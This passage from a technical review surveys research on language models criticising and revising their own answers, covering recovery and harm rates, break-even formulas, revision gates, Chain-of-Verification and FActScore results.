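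The judge's ability matters too. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions to difficult math problems, including their own. Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's, so those errors may have been hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as correct, regardless of which model wrote them. A weaker outside judge like this would add little to a gate.

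A stronger model from the same family can find more problems than a weaker one. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more unsupported additions than a Claude Haiku model had found in the same answers. The paper attributes most of this gap to the Haiku model's leniency, not to self-preference. The Haiku model had also found a small difference between two models' answers, but it disappeared when Sonnet judged them.

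Using several judges may work better than replacing the author as judge. In Pombal and colleagues' test of writing instructions, a majority vote of five models was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, but still some. Song tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining models. Because the errors were planted, Claude may also have found them easier to spot than its own mistakes.

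## What revision repairs and what it breaks

After finding an error in its draft, the model still has to fix it, and its revision can leave the error in place or make a correct part wrong.

### Following good criticism and resisting bad

Madaan and colleagues also checked how the model used the feedback in their dialogue sample. It ignored good feedback in 25% of cases and introduced a new problem in 20%. It was robust to incorrect or generic feedback in 60% of cases and not robust to it in 10%. These figures add up to 115%, so the categories must overlap or use different totals.

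Revision is hard because the model has to judge for itself whether the criticism is fair, as two examples from Madaan and colleagues show. In one, the criticism is that a reply offers no new information, and the revision is a warm thank-you with a request for podcast recommendations. Madaan and colleagues class this as ignoring good feedback. In the other, the criticism is almost identical, and the revision is an exclamation over a group of 25 people with a question about a trip to Australia. They class this as robust to bad feedback. Both revisions respond to a complaint about missing information with a friendly question, and whether that was a mistake depends on whether the complaint was fair.

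In code and mathematics, the model sometimes improved its output despite flawed feedback. Among 35 successful revisions, the feedback was accurate in 61% and partly wrong in 33%. Most failures in these tasks came from bad feedback, so they don't show how well a model revises when the feedback is good.

*Feedback Friction*, a 2025 study in which models retried wrong answers up to ten times, comes closer to testing that. Jiang and colleagues compared each model's score with a target, the score it would reach if it made full use of explanations written with access to the correct answer. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below their targets on the AIME mathematics problems and 3% to 8% below on the GPQA science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was the strongest model in the study, and most of its remaining errors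 occurred because it didn't use feedback that was clear and accurate.

On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options. A model that crossed off each rejected option would solve any four-option question by its fourth attempt. The researchers tried making the output more random and blocking answers that had already failed. Both helped, but neither raised the models to that level. The researchers ruled out overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter as causes. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain the problem either.

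In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that some models made characteristic errors even when a program gave them correct and complete feedback. When the researchers kept a draft fixed and varied only the number of words to add or remove, Gemma 2 9B usually came close to the requested change, while Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more exact than smaller ones.

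Llama 3.1 8B met the length rules more often when it started from drafts by three other models (81.2% to 85.4% of cases) than when it started from its own (76.2%). Once a model had repeated an earlier failed draft, it was much less likely to succeed later. Removing the earlier exchanges from the prompt changed how often models stopped repeating failed drafts, but it didn't reliably improve the final result.

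### When a revision is a fresh answer

A revised answer can be better because the model reviewed its first answer or simply because it had another try. To separate these effects, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of second attempt. In one, the model saw its first answer and could keep or change it. In the other, it answered again without seeing the first answer. The researchers ran both versions ten times with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

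On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, seeing the first answer made no significant difference to four of the five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse, scoring 80.9% when it saw the first answer and 82.9% when it didn't. On a more subjective task, estimating the 1-to-10 rating that accompanied a film review, all five did worse, with squared errors 8% to 29% larger. On questions about the order of events, the paper reports no significant improvement, but its table shows one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 53.0% to 54.8%. Human annotators who followed the same procedure improved on all three tasks.

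On the multiple-choice questions, the models changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but the new answers were often wrong too. When Tao and colleagues told the models which answers were wrong, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, slightly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among the other three options. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, at 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, presumably because they often gave the same answer again.

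Part of the damage came from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. With a neutral prompt, the models changed far fewer film ratings and lost less accuracy, but still some. Revision also lowered the accuracy of somewhat newer models on the multiple-choice questions, with GPT-5.2 falling from 84.2% to 83.1%.

Tao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a model can't become more certain of the right answer without new information. This argument is convincing when the model lacks a fact, such as a birthday. But a second pass gives the model more computation, which can help when the answer follows from the prompt, as in the logic puzzles where Stav and colleagues found large gains.

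A revision can be worse than a fresh answer. In one of Madaan and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT criticised and revised school mathematics solutions by Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. The score rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, but ChatGPT solved 74.8% of problems from the same benchmark when it wrote the first draft itself. If it had treated each revision as a new attempt, it should have scored about 75%, so the weak drafts seem to have held it back.

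### Counting repairs and damage

An accuracy score before and after revision hides how many answers changed in each direction. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counts the two kinds of change separately, using two rates:

recovery rate R = recoveries / wrong first answers

harm rate H = harmful flips / right first answers

Suppose a model answers N questions and a share A of its first answers are right. It then has (1 − A)N wrong answers, of which revision repairs a share R, and AN right answers, of which revision breaks a share H. Subtracting the damage from the repairs and dividing by N gives

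net change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

Zhang's results for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, show how the two terms can have opposite effects.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 2,762 | 159 |
| **Wrong at first** | 122 | 227 |

Of the 3,270 first answers, 2,921 were right, so A is 89.3%. Revision repaired 122 of the 349 wrong answers, so R is 35.0%, and it broke 159 of the right ones, so H is 5.4%. Putting these into the formula gives

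0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054 ≈ −0.011

The model fixed more than a third of its errors, but its overall score still fell by 1.1 percentage points. Zhang's 95% interval for the change is −2.1 to −0.1, so the drop is probably real but could be very small.

### Where revision breaks even

Revision neither helps nor hurts when the two terms are equal. Setting the net change to zero and solving for H gives the highest harm rate that a model can have without losing accuracy:

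break-even H = R · (1 − A) / A

For Llama-3.1-70B this is 4.2%, a little below its actual 5.4%. The next table keeps the recovery rate at 35% and varies only the accuracy of the first answers.

| First answers right | Break-even harm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 0.35% |

The limit falls as first answers become more accurate because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to break. At 50% accuracy there is one wrong answer for every right one, but at 99% there is one for every 99 right ones. A model with excellent first answers therefore has to leave almost all of them unchanged, or revision will break more answers than it repairs.

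Phi-4-reasoning-plus came close to that situation on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. It got 1,220 of 1,319 problems right at first. Revision repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers but broke 31 of the right ones. A harm rate of only 2.5% was enough to cancel a recovery rate of 27%. (Many of its reasoning texts hit a length limit before they were finished, so the result may not hold for the model with more room to reason.)

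Llama-3.1-8B shows the opposite case on GSM8K. It repaired 35.0% of its errors, the same rate as the 70B model on BoolQ, and its harm rate was far worse, at 19.1%. Accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, because only 230 of its 1,319 first answers were right. Revision repaired 381 errors and broke 44 right answers, and accuracy would have risen even if it had broken all 230.

The formula can also be solved for the accuracy at which revision stops paying:

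break-even A = R / (R + H)

With the 70B model's rates, that is 86.5%. The calculation holds R and H fixed, but a more accurate model may also be better at recognising when its answer is right, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that revision will hurt.

### What 29 models gained and lost

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 82 combinations of model and test. The third test, Corr2Cause, involves judging whether a claim about causes follows from a list of correlations. The models received no new evidence before revising.

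| Test | Combinations | Revision lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 |

The BoolQ result fits the break-even formula. Accuracy on first answers ranged from 78% to 91%, so even a modest harm rate could outweigh the repairs. Twelve of the 20 losses were under one percentage point.

Accuracy doesn't explain everything, though. On GSM8K, Gemma 3 12B got only 17.8% of its first answers right and 5.8% after revision, so it must have changed at least two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones.

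Some of the largest changes may be due more to the format of the answers than to their content. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't read it. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, well below what guessing yes or no would score, which suggests that many revised answers were unreadable. The starting scores on GSM8K are also surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-72B got 40.9%, far below ChatGPT's score in 2023. At least one of Zhang's runs limited answers to 256 tokens. If the first answer was cut off or badly formatted, a revision could gain a point just by stating the answer properly.

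The wording of the revision instruction also affected accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers on BoolQ. A neutral one asked them to double-check and not to change an answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Two encouraged them to keep their answers, one more strongly than the other, and two encouraged them to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. As the push to switch got stronger, harmful flips increased more than recoveries did. Zhang doesn't give margins of error for this comparison, so small differences between the instructions may be due to chance.

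A program can also make keeping the first answer the default. In one GSM8K run, OLMo-3-7B had to write either "KEEP" or "CHANGE", and the program counted most unclear replies as "KEEP". The model had the same 533 right answers before and after revision, so the rule prevented every repair as well as all damage.

### Gates that decide before revising

Ideally, a system would revise only the answers that revision will improve. Zhang tried to predict these with a learned gate, a small statistical model that uses features of the first answer to determine whether to request a revision. These features include the probabilities the language model assigned to its words, the answer's length and whether it has the right format. The gate learns from questions with known answers, where the researcher can check whether each revision helped or did harm.

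The gate runs before a revision is generated, so it saves the computation for any revision it skips. A system could instead generate every revision and then choose between the two versions, which would give it more information for the choice but save no computation.

The results ranged from a large improvement to a complete failure. All figures are percentages of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revise everything | Gate |
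|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate let through 276 recoveries and 106 harmful flips, a net gain of 170 correct answers. It scored 13.7 points higher than revising every answer, so it must have blocked at least 448 harmful flips. With Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the gain came from revision itself, and the gate added only 0.6 points.

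With Qwen3-Coder, the gate prevented a gain of nearly 28 points on Corr2Cause. But the model's rise to 83.7% may have come mainly from switching to the more common answer. Three of the models in the study score exactly 84.77% on this test with their first answers, an unlikely coincidence unless each gives the same answer to almost every question. The revision prompt asked models to correct any answer that the premises didn't justify, which may have pushed them towards "no".

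For each combination of model and test, Zhang also tried choosing one of three policies: keep every first answer, revise every answer, or use the gate. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't link every result to the settings that produced it, or show that the questions used to build each gate were separate from those used to test it. Some earlier versions of the program set their thresholds using the validation questions they were given. If that happened here, the 86.0% for Qwen2.5-7B is too high. The counts of accepted changes come from a separate summary that Zhang couldn't match question by question to the accuracy figures, although the arithmetic agrees. The study also leaves out commercial frontier models and doesn't test whether a gate built for one task works on another.

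### Another round or another draft

A designer with spare computing time can use it to revise a draft again or write a new one. Two 2026 papers with the same lead researchers reached different conclusions about which is better.

In *Refining Over Resampling* (August 2026), Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues had small open models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put each solution through four rounds of criticism and correction, and then take the most common answer. On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0%, compared with 29.4% from a vote over eight unrevised solutions.

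In that comparison, revision used far more computation. Each round took three queries, and eight revised solutions needed 104 queries in total, compared with 8 for eight unrevised ones. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions but not the total computation. They also ran a version without the criticism step, which reached 55.6%, so most of the gain came from reworking the solutions, and the written criticism added only 2.4 points.

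In October, the same lead researchers compared revision with voting at equal computation (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Replay Refinement*). Their method revises a solution until it stops changing and then starts a new one. It matched voting on unrevised solutions in three of five mathematics tests and trailed by up to 7.3 points in the other two. Revising left enough computation for only about a sixth as many votes. On one graphics processor, however, the method was faster with the same accuracy, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting.

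Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, found a clearer disadvantage for self-criticism. The study compared methods that generated the same amount of text, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests. Models that inspected their own output did worse than repeated sampling in all 18 comparisons between the two approaches, and ten of the differences were statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and an always-retry version of a similar method still trailed repeated sampling by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

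The original form of Reflexion, a similar method, retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model looked efficient only because it judged every answer correct and so never retried. Mirzaei tested only small models, and stronger ones may use their own criticism better.

These results don't transfer directly to conversation. Voting works when many attempts end in the same number, but ten good replies to a question about a restaurant will all be worded differently. The evidence is more favourable to revision for outputs without a single right answer. In Madaan and colleagues' experiment, human judges preferred one revised output to four unrevised ones.

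### Knowing when to stop

In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026), an outside check scores each draft, and a program revises again only if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost of another query. These stopping rules were more cost-efficient than earlier ones, but they depend on a check that measures what matters.

Average scores from Self-Refine show how the calculation works. They combine results from three models.

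| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Using 20 to 30 given words | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

If a round is worth running only when it adds at least 4 points, it makes sense to run one round on the code task, none on the sentiment task and two on the word task.

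Another option is to stop when the text stops changing. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, the model always picks its most probable next word, and its prompt contains only the question and the current solution, so the same input always produces the same output. If a revision reproduces the solution exactly, every later round will too, so the program can stop without losing anything. In 49% of cases, the first revision reproduced the solution exactly. Bilal and colleagues stress that an unchanged solution isn't necessarily correct. The rule wouldn't hold for Self-Refine, where the output is partly random and the prompt grows each round.

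Exact repetition is probably too strict a test for when to stop revising free text. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewriting the abstracts of machine-learning papers. The model made most of its edits in the first few rounds but kept making small changes after that. The paper suggests stopping once the number of edits and the length of the text have settled. This would save queries, but a stable text can still be wrong. GPT-4 had settled into swapping near-synonyms in its translation about diabetic mice while the main errors remained.

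### When to revise a dialogue reply

Most of these experiments used questions with a single right answer, so any conclusion about dialogue is an inference. A chatbot's reply can contain several claims, and one revision can correct a false claim while spoiling a true one, so it makes more sense to count repairs and damage claim by claim.

If the rates for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ also held for the claims in a reply, revision would repair 35.0% of the false claims and break 5.4% of the true ones. It would then increase the number of true claims only if the draft had at least one false claim for every six or so true ones. On average, it would add about 0.13 true claims to a draft with four true claims and one false one, but remove about 0.27 from a draft with five true claims and no false ones. The real rates will differ, but the calculation suggests that routinely revising good drafts is a bad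 idea.

A designer may also consider a harmful flip worse than a missed repair, since the user would have received a correct answer if the program had left the draft alone. Zhang's study includes a formula that gives harm a weight λ. If p is the estimated probability that a draft is right, and the cost of the extra query is ignored, revision is worthwhile when

p < R / (R + λH)

With the same rates and equal weights, the program should revise drafts that are less than 86.5% likely to be right. If breaking a right answer counts three times as much as repairing a wrong one, the threshold falls to about 68%. The estimate of p has to be realistic, but models tend to overrate their own drafts. The formula also assumes that recovery and harm rates are the same for confident and doubtful drafts, which is unlikely.

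A specific fault is therefore a better reason to revise than general doubt. The first draft about The Nirala's beer ignored five relevant reviews, an omission that a program could detect and the model could repair. The second draft already reported both sides, so asking the model to "check this again" would have put several true statements at risk for little possible improvement. If a critic noticed that the reviews were about drinks in general, the revision prompt could mention this and ask the model to leave the rest unchanged.

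One revision seems a sensible limit for most replies, with another only if a check still finds a specific fault. If the new version repeats an earlier failed draft, the program should probably use the next query to write a fresh draft instead. It should keep the first draft as a candidate, so a bad revision doesn't automatically replace it.

Designers can measure the two rates on their own system by having people grade drafts and revisions, but a small sample won't be enough if the harm rate is close to the break-even rate. Llama-3.1-70B's harm rate was only 1.2 percentage points above its break-even rate. To detect a difference that small, a team would need to grade about 1,400 correct drafts, along with their revisions.

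## Self-criticism from memory alone and factual accuracy

Without a search engine or a document in its prompt, a chatbot can check a factual claim only against what it learned in training. Its draft and its critique therefore draw on the same knowledge, with the same gaps and errors. A revision can still be more accurate than the draft, but only if the draft didn't make full use of what the model learned.

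### What a second look can add

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express this limit mathematically. In a simplified form, let A be the correct answer, M the trained model and r its revised reply, and let I(A; r) be the amount of information that r carries about A. If the question gives no clue to the answer, as with a birthday, everything that r contains about A must have come through M, so

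I(A; r) ≤ I(A; M)

A first draft may contain much less information about A than I(A; M), so a revision can contain more than the draft without violating the inequality.

In an example from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a model is asked to name politicians born in New York, and its draft begins with Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where Clinton was born, the model correctly answers Chicago. The separate question calls for a single fact, while writing the list means finding suitable names and checking their birthplaces at the same time.

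Self-criticism from memory could fix a slip like this one. It can't supply a fact the model never learned, and if the model learned something false from its training text, the critic will probably approve the error. So the benefit depends on how many of a model's factual errors are slips, which only experiments can show.

### The 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Huang and colleagues had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again with that review in the prompt. They tested encyclopaedic facts with 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, but gave the models no articles to read. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

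| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 26 | 49 |
| After one round of self-criticism | 25 | 49 |
| After two rounds | 25 | 43 |
| Revision only while the answer is wrong | 29 | 59 |

For the last row, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. This prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, but a chatbot can't use this check with real users because it has no answer key.

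GPT-4's score fell from 49 to 43 on 100 HotpotQA questions, a difference of only six answers, and Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their detailed analysis because the sample was so small. Still, the results show that the models didn't recover many facts by reviewing their answers.

The effect was much larger on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so a request to reconsider can push the model towards one of them. The prompt also told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that the answer has problems.

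They tried three review prompts with two other models. The most neutral one began with a statement that the answer could be correct or incorrect. With this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's score on CommonSenseQA went from 84.0% to 81.5% after one round and 83.0% after two, a difference of a few answers out of 200. Llama-2's score still fell from 64.0% to 37.5%. None of the three prompts raised either model's score on this test.

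GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA when a program used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising its answer. Each question has five options, so a program that crossed off the first wrong answer and allowed two random guesses among the other four would correct half of the errors and raise the score to 87.9%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from extra guesses.

Three copies of ChatGPT debated school mathematics problems by reading one another's answers and revising their own. They were less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. After one round of debate, which took six responses in total, they got 83.2% of the problems right, compared with 85.3% for the vote. With nine responses, the scores were 83.0% and 88.2%. Because the problems were mathematical, this comparison doesn't directly measure factual accuracy.

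### Why earlier studies reported gains

Kamoi and colleagues attribute many of the positive results to two features of the experiments. The first is that some experiments used correct answers during revision. *Reflexion* (2023), for example, reports a 14% improvement on HotpotQA "without access to the ground truth answer". The model wasn't shown the correct answer, but Kamoi and colleagues say the method generated feedback by comparing each attempt with that answer, so the feedback revealed whether the attempt was wrong.

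Other studies started from drafts that a better prompt would have improved. If the initial prompt leaves out a requirement and the criticism prompt adds it, the revision may improve only because the model now has the missing requirement.

In Self-Refine's word-list task, ChatGPT's score rose from 44% to 67%, but Huang and colleagues found that the original drafting prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all the given words. When they added this requirement to the prompt, a similar version of ChatGPT scored 81.8% without any revision, and self-criticism lowered this to 75.1%. The original gain is therefore weak evidence that the model needed to criticise its own draft.

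After setting aside such experiments, Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is producing reliable feedback. Rui Zhang, who co-wrote the survey, told *Communications of the ACM* for its article "Self-Correction in Large Language Models" that models "could only do self-correction on very specific tasks".

One exception in the survey is a reply whose parts are easy to check separately. For example, if the model lists politicians born in a given place, it can check each birthplace without considering the rest of the list. Kamoi and colleagues accept that for such tasks, recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it.

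### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala and colleagues built their method, Chain-of-Verification or CoVe, around such separate checks. It has four steps, all carried out by the same model without a search:

1. Write a draft reply.
2. Write questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. Answer those questions and compare the answers with the draft.
4. Write a final reply that takes the results into account.

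If a draft gives 1846 to 1848 as the dates of the Mexican–American War, the model might generate the question "When did the Mexican American war start and end?" The question leaves out the dates, so the model has to recall them again.

The prompt for step 3 should also leave out the draft. A language model tends to repeat text from its prompt, so if the prompt includes the false dates, the model may copy them into its answer. The answer would then match the draft without being independent evidence for it.

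Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four versions of the method. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version puts each question in a separate prompt so that one answer can't influence the next. The factor+revise version adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the new answer with the draft.

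With n checking questions, the factored version takes n + 3 queries and factor+revise takes 2n + 3. A draft with 16 claims and one question for each would need 35 queries with factor+revise. The checking questions can run in parallel, so the wait need not be 35 times as long as for one query.

In one test, Llama 65B had to name people in a given profession who were born in a given city. The researchers gave this base model 56 such questions and guided it with worked examples.

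| | Correct names per list | Wrong names per list | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The two-step version removed about three quarters of the wrong names, but also about a third of the correct ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small, but the final list contained only about one name on average, and that name was still more likely to be wrong than right.

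When the model answered a separate question about each name, about 70% of its answers were correct. This isn't directly comparable with the 17% of names that were correct in the drafts, because recalling a known person's birthplace is a different task from thinking of someone born in Boston. The 70% figure helps explain the lost names, though. If the model can confirm only 70% of the correct names, the number per list should fall from 0.59 to about 0.41, close to what the researchers measured.

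The results are more encouraging on short factual questions with several answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. With the factored version, the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of all the correct answers that it found rose from 38% to 46%. Deleting doubtful answers can't raise the second figure, so the model must have added some correct answers that were missing from its drafts.

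The form of the questions also affects precision. On a harder set of lists based on Wikipedia categories, the factored version reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. A question like "Was Clinton born in New York?" puts the error back into the prompt, which the separate prompts are meant to avoid.

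### FActScore and the biographies

Counting correct names works for lists, but a paragraph can mix true and false claims in a single sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, handle this by splitting a reply into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. For a reply y and a trusted source such as Wikipedia,

f(y) = facts in y that the source supports / all facts in y

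A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. One system wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year. Wikipedia lists him as Pitcher of the Week, so the claim about the award counts as unsupported even if the rest of the sentence is right.

FActScore measures agreement with a chosen source. The model writes without access to that source, so if the source is a reliable encyclopaedia, the score is a reasonable stand-in for factuality.

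People who checked biographies written by ChatGPT found that 58.3% of the facts were supported, about 32% were unsupported, and about 10% were irrelevant. ChatGPT's score is the share of supported facts, so irrelevant facts lower it too. The score excludes the 14.2% of requests that ChatGPT declined to answer. It fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

Because FActScore measures only precision, a model can raise its score by writing less. Dhuliawala and colleagues used an automatic version of FActScore to test CoVe on biographies. The last two columns of this table are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average score by the average number of facts.

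| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full method cut unsupported or irrelevant facts by about half and lost about one supported fact in twenty. This is much better than the result for lists, and is the strongest evidence here that self-criticism can improve factual accuracy from memory alone. The factored version lost more supported facts, so the explicit comparison with the draft seems to help the model keep the right facts.

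Llama with CoVe also scored higher than ChatGPT, which got 58.7 on the automatic measure. But ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 facts, of which about 20 were supported, more than twice as many supported facts as in Llama's. A user who wanted to learn about the person might prefer the longer biography, despite its roughly 14 unsupported facts.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared CoVe with single replies, so their results don't show whether using 35 queries in another way would have worked as well. A system with web search still did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that CoVe may confirm a wrong answer in specialised fields such as engineering because it has no outside data. Asking in a separate prompt prevents copying, but it doesn't help if the model gives the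 same false answer each time.

### ChatGPT's reflections on factual questions

In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) tested ChatGPT's self-criticism on two sets of factual questions. ChatGPT answered each question four times, criticised each answer separately, and then wrote a final answer after reading all four answers and criticisms. They also had it write a final answer from the four answers alone, to separate the effect of the criticism from that of the extra attempts.

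| Test and measure | Single answer | Four answers | Four answers with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, BLEURT | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| TruthfulQA, word overlap | 57.5 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| HotpotQA, judged by people | 80.3 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 50.5 | 47.3 | 37.0 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores may have improved there because the model's training data often contains both the popular mistake and its correction, so the model can produce the correction when it reviews its answer. However, the scores measure similarity to reference answers, so a better-worded answer could gain points without being more truthful.

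On HotpotQA, criticism lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Exact match makes the damage look three times as large, presumably because ChatGPT often gave the right answer in different words after reflecting. The same effect may account for part of GPT-4's drop in Huang and colleagues' test, which also used exact match. (ChatGPT's exact-match score before reflection was about twice as high as theirs for GPT-3.5, so the tests probably differed in other ways too.)

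Li and colleagues then found that reflection helped when most of the candidate answers to a HotpotQA question were wrong and did harm when most were right. In a version of the experiment with ten candidates, some of them deliberately misleading, reflection went from helping to doing harm when about 20% of the candidates were correct for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones.

A chatbot has no measure of how many of its answers are correct, and an attempt to have GPT-4 estimate the share didn't work well. Li and colleagues suggest using agreement instead, by asking the question several times and having the model reflect only if the answers differ. That seems sensible for occasional errors, but a model that has firmly learned something false will give the same wrong answer every time.

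### Newer models and repaired formats

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, which tests many self-correction methods on the same questions. Its results are more positive than those from 2023. On HotpotQA, the first answers were right 80.8% of the time, averaged across several models. Self-Refine raised this by 4.7 points and CoVe by 2.3, while a version of Reflexion without outside tools lowered it by 11.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, with no revision, added 2.5 points, slightly more than CoVe.

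They also report that CoVe corrected 52.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong HotpotQA answers and changed 6.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because the model was already right 88.3% of the time, those rates imply a net gain of only about 0.2 percentage points.

CorrectBench's largest gains came on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. The average score rose from 18.6% to 37.4% with CoVe and to 40.7% with Self-Refine. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. The starting score was below that, which suggests that part of the gain came from repaired formatting, as in Zhang's tests.

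Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, developed a way to measure this effect. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = change in content + answers that become readable − answers that become unreadable

The first part covers only questions where the scoring program could read the answer both before and after revision. The other two count correct answers gained or lost because the program could read only the original or only the revised answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and 20 answers are cut off before the end. If revision completes 15 of those correctly and changes nothing else, the score rises by 15 points, but the first part, the change in content, is zero.

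The format effects were larger than the content effect on the model and task combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable. Chen and colleagues also forced the models to finish their existing reasoning with a readable answer, which closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change in content. In a smaller check with two much larger models, the total change reached 27.5 points, while the content change was exactly zero in all five cases.

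Most of this work used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and forcing an answer may itself affect what a model chooses. Still, the work gives good reason to distrust a gain from self-criticism if the study doesn't report how many first answers were unreadable. Human judges or a flexible scoring method would reduce the problem in dialogue, where a reply doesn't need a fixed format.

The 2026 study by Stav and colleagues also shows a contrast between checkable puzzles and questions that need knowledge. On logic puzzles, revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require expert knowledge and reasoning. The last two columns are percentages of all questions.

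| Model | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

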